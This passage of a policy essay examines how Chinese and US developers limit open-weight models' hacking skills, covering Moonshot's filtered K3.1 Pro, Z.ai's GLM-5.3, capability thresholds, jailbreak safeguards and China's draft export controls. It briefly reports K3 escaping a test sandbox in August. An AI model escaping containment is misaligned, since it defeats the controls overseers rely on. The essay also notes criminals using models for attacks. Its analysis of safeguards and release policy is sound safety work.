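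Most criminals can't get an unrestricted version of a closed model like Mythos 5, so their realistic alternative to K3.1 Pro is another open model. K3.1 Pro can therefore stay behind the best closed models and still give criminals capabilities they didn't have before. It probably did, given its lead over other open models on ExploitBench. Moonshot's rule of staying behind the frontier also loosens whenever a closed model improves. Now that GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into Zero Energy, Moonshot could release an open model nearly as strong without breaking the rule.

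Moonshot's best reply is that defenders also gain from the release. It argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. Colville quotes the company's hope of spreading this defensive capability "rather than concentrating it in a few proprietary systems". The argument is serious for software that somebody maintains but weaker for neglected systems, because defenders benefit only if someone runs the model and then applies the fix, while an attacker only has to run the model.

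Comparing a new open model with the strongest open model already available would be more useful, because that measures the difference the release makes.

### Measured skill or missing data?

Anthropic matches its safeguards to the hacking skill it measures. When Opus 5.5 caught up with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks. One objection to this approach is that tests often understate what a model can do. UK AISI calls even the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and it had expected the test to last much longer. Anthropic can answer that it hosts its models, so it can tighten a classifier the day after it finds that a model is more capable than tests showed. An open-weight developer can't do this after release, so it needs a larger margin beforehand.

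Other groups put more weight on the training data. According to Colville, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a report in September that identified filtering as a possible way to stop open models from giving bad actors powerful hacking tools. Only weeks earlier, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained in cyber skills, arguing that an open world "must also have an open shield". The two positions look inconsistent, though Z.ai could say that filtering is one option among several and that it chose to equip defenders instead.

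Filtering is only a heuristic. It doesn't guarantee that the finished model will lack the skill, and K3.1 Pro is evidence of this. Probably the best defence of filtering comes from Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, who told Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect", and that no current method can eliminate a model's risk. A heuristic can be worth using if it is cheap and nobody treats it as proof that the model is safe.

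### Tencent, Alibaba and China's draft export controls

Several Chinese developers have recently limited their models' hacking skills or restricted access to the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, though it is unclear how. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become capable of real harm. A DeepSeek researcher told a conference in November that the company was considering whether to restrict some of its models' capabilities, according to Colville. In October, the security firm CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

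Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. For a company whose open models are among the most downloaded in the world, this is a bigger change than filtering would be. Users can no longer download and customise the full version, but Alibaba keeps control of it without having to make it worse at anything.

The Chinese government was moving in the same direction. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, cites a Reuters report from 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on AI models. In October the Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. Language models the government considers "world-leading" could face limits on overseas deployment.

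The controls were still a proposal when Ding and Anderson wrote about them in mid-November. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes them in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

Ding and Anderson report that the cuts in hacking ability followed the government's draft proposal, but the draft can't have been Moonshot's original reason for them. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared, far too soon to have cleaned the data and retrained the model. The company may have reacted to the signals in July or to K3's escape from a test sandbox in August, or it may have had its own reasons.

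### Choosing how to release a model

Developers have options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a more graduated approach to open-weight models. It finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there are no commonly adopted standards.

| Choice | Example | Control after release | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
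| Remove hacking data, then publish the weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Almost none | Much of the skill may remain |
| Give defenders early access, then publish the weights | GLM-5.3 | Almost none | The head start may be short |
| Keep the weights | Alibaba's latest flagship Qwen | Monitoring, bans, repairs | Users can't run or adapt the full model |
| Keep the weights and vet users for the riskiest skills | Mythos 5.2 | The same, plus control over who gets in | Some defenders will not get access |

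These choices combine well. Moonshot could have removed the hacking data and given maintainers of important software access to the model two months before publishing the weights. The early access would probably have given them more time than the filter did, and its length would have been known in advance.

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer should test the finished model before it promises a release date, and test it again after further training to restore the withheld skill. If the results are worse than expected, it can still keep the weights private. A developer that plans the release around its intention to withhold a skill may find out too late that the skill came back.

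### Do the rules look at skill or intention?

OpenAI's safety framework defines Critical, its highest cyber threshold, by what a model can do, whether or not OpenAI meant to train those skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Anthropic also bases its two tiers of cyber risk on what a model can do.

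Governments seem to be taking a similar approach. In June the US Commerce Department put controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking capabilities, according to FDD, though it has since removed them. China's draft refers to tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. It is less clear how the draft would treat a general coding model that is also good at finding flaws, since it could cover only purpose-built tools or almost every strong model.

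Under a capability threshold, withholding helps a developer only if it brings the model's measured skill below the threshold. K3.1 Pro's developer would get no credit for removing data if the model still scored too high, and Z.ai would face no extra penalty for deliberately training the skill into GLM-5.3. This seems right for judging danger, since an attacker doesn't care how the model learned. For open models, though, the result also depends on which version the regulator tests. A model could score below the threshold at release and above it after someone else trains it further.
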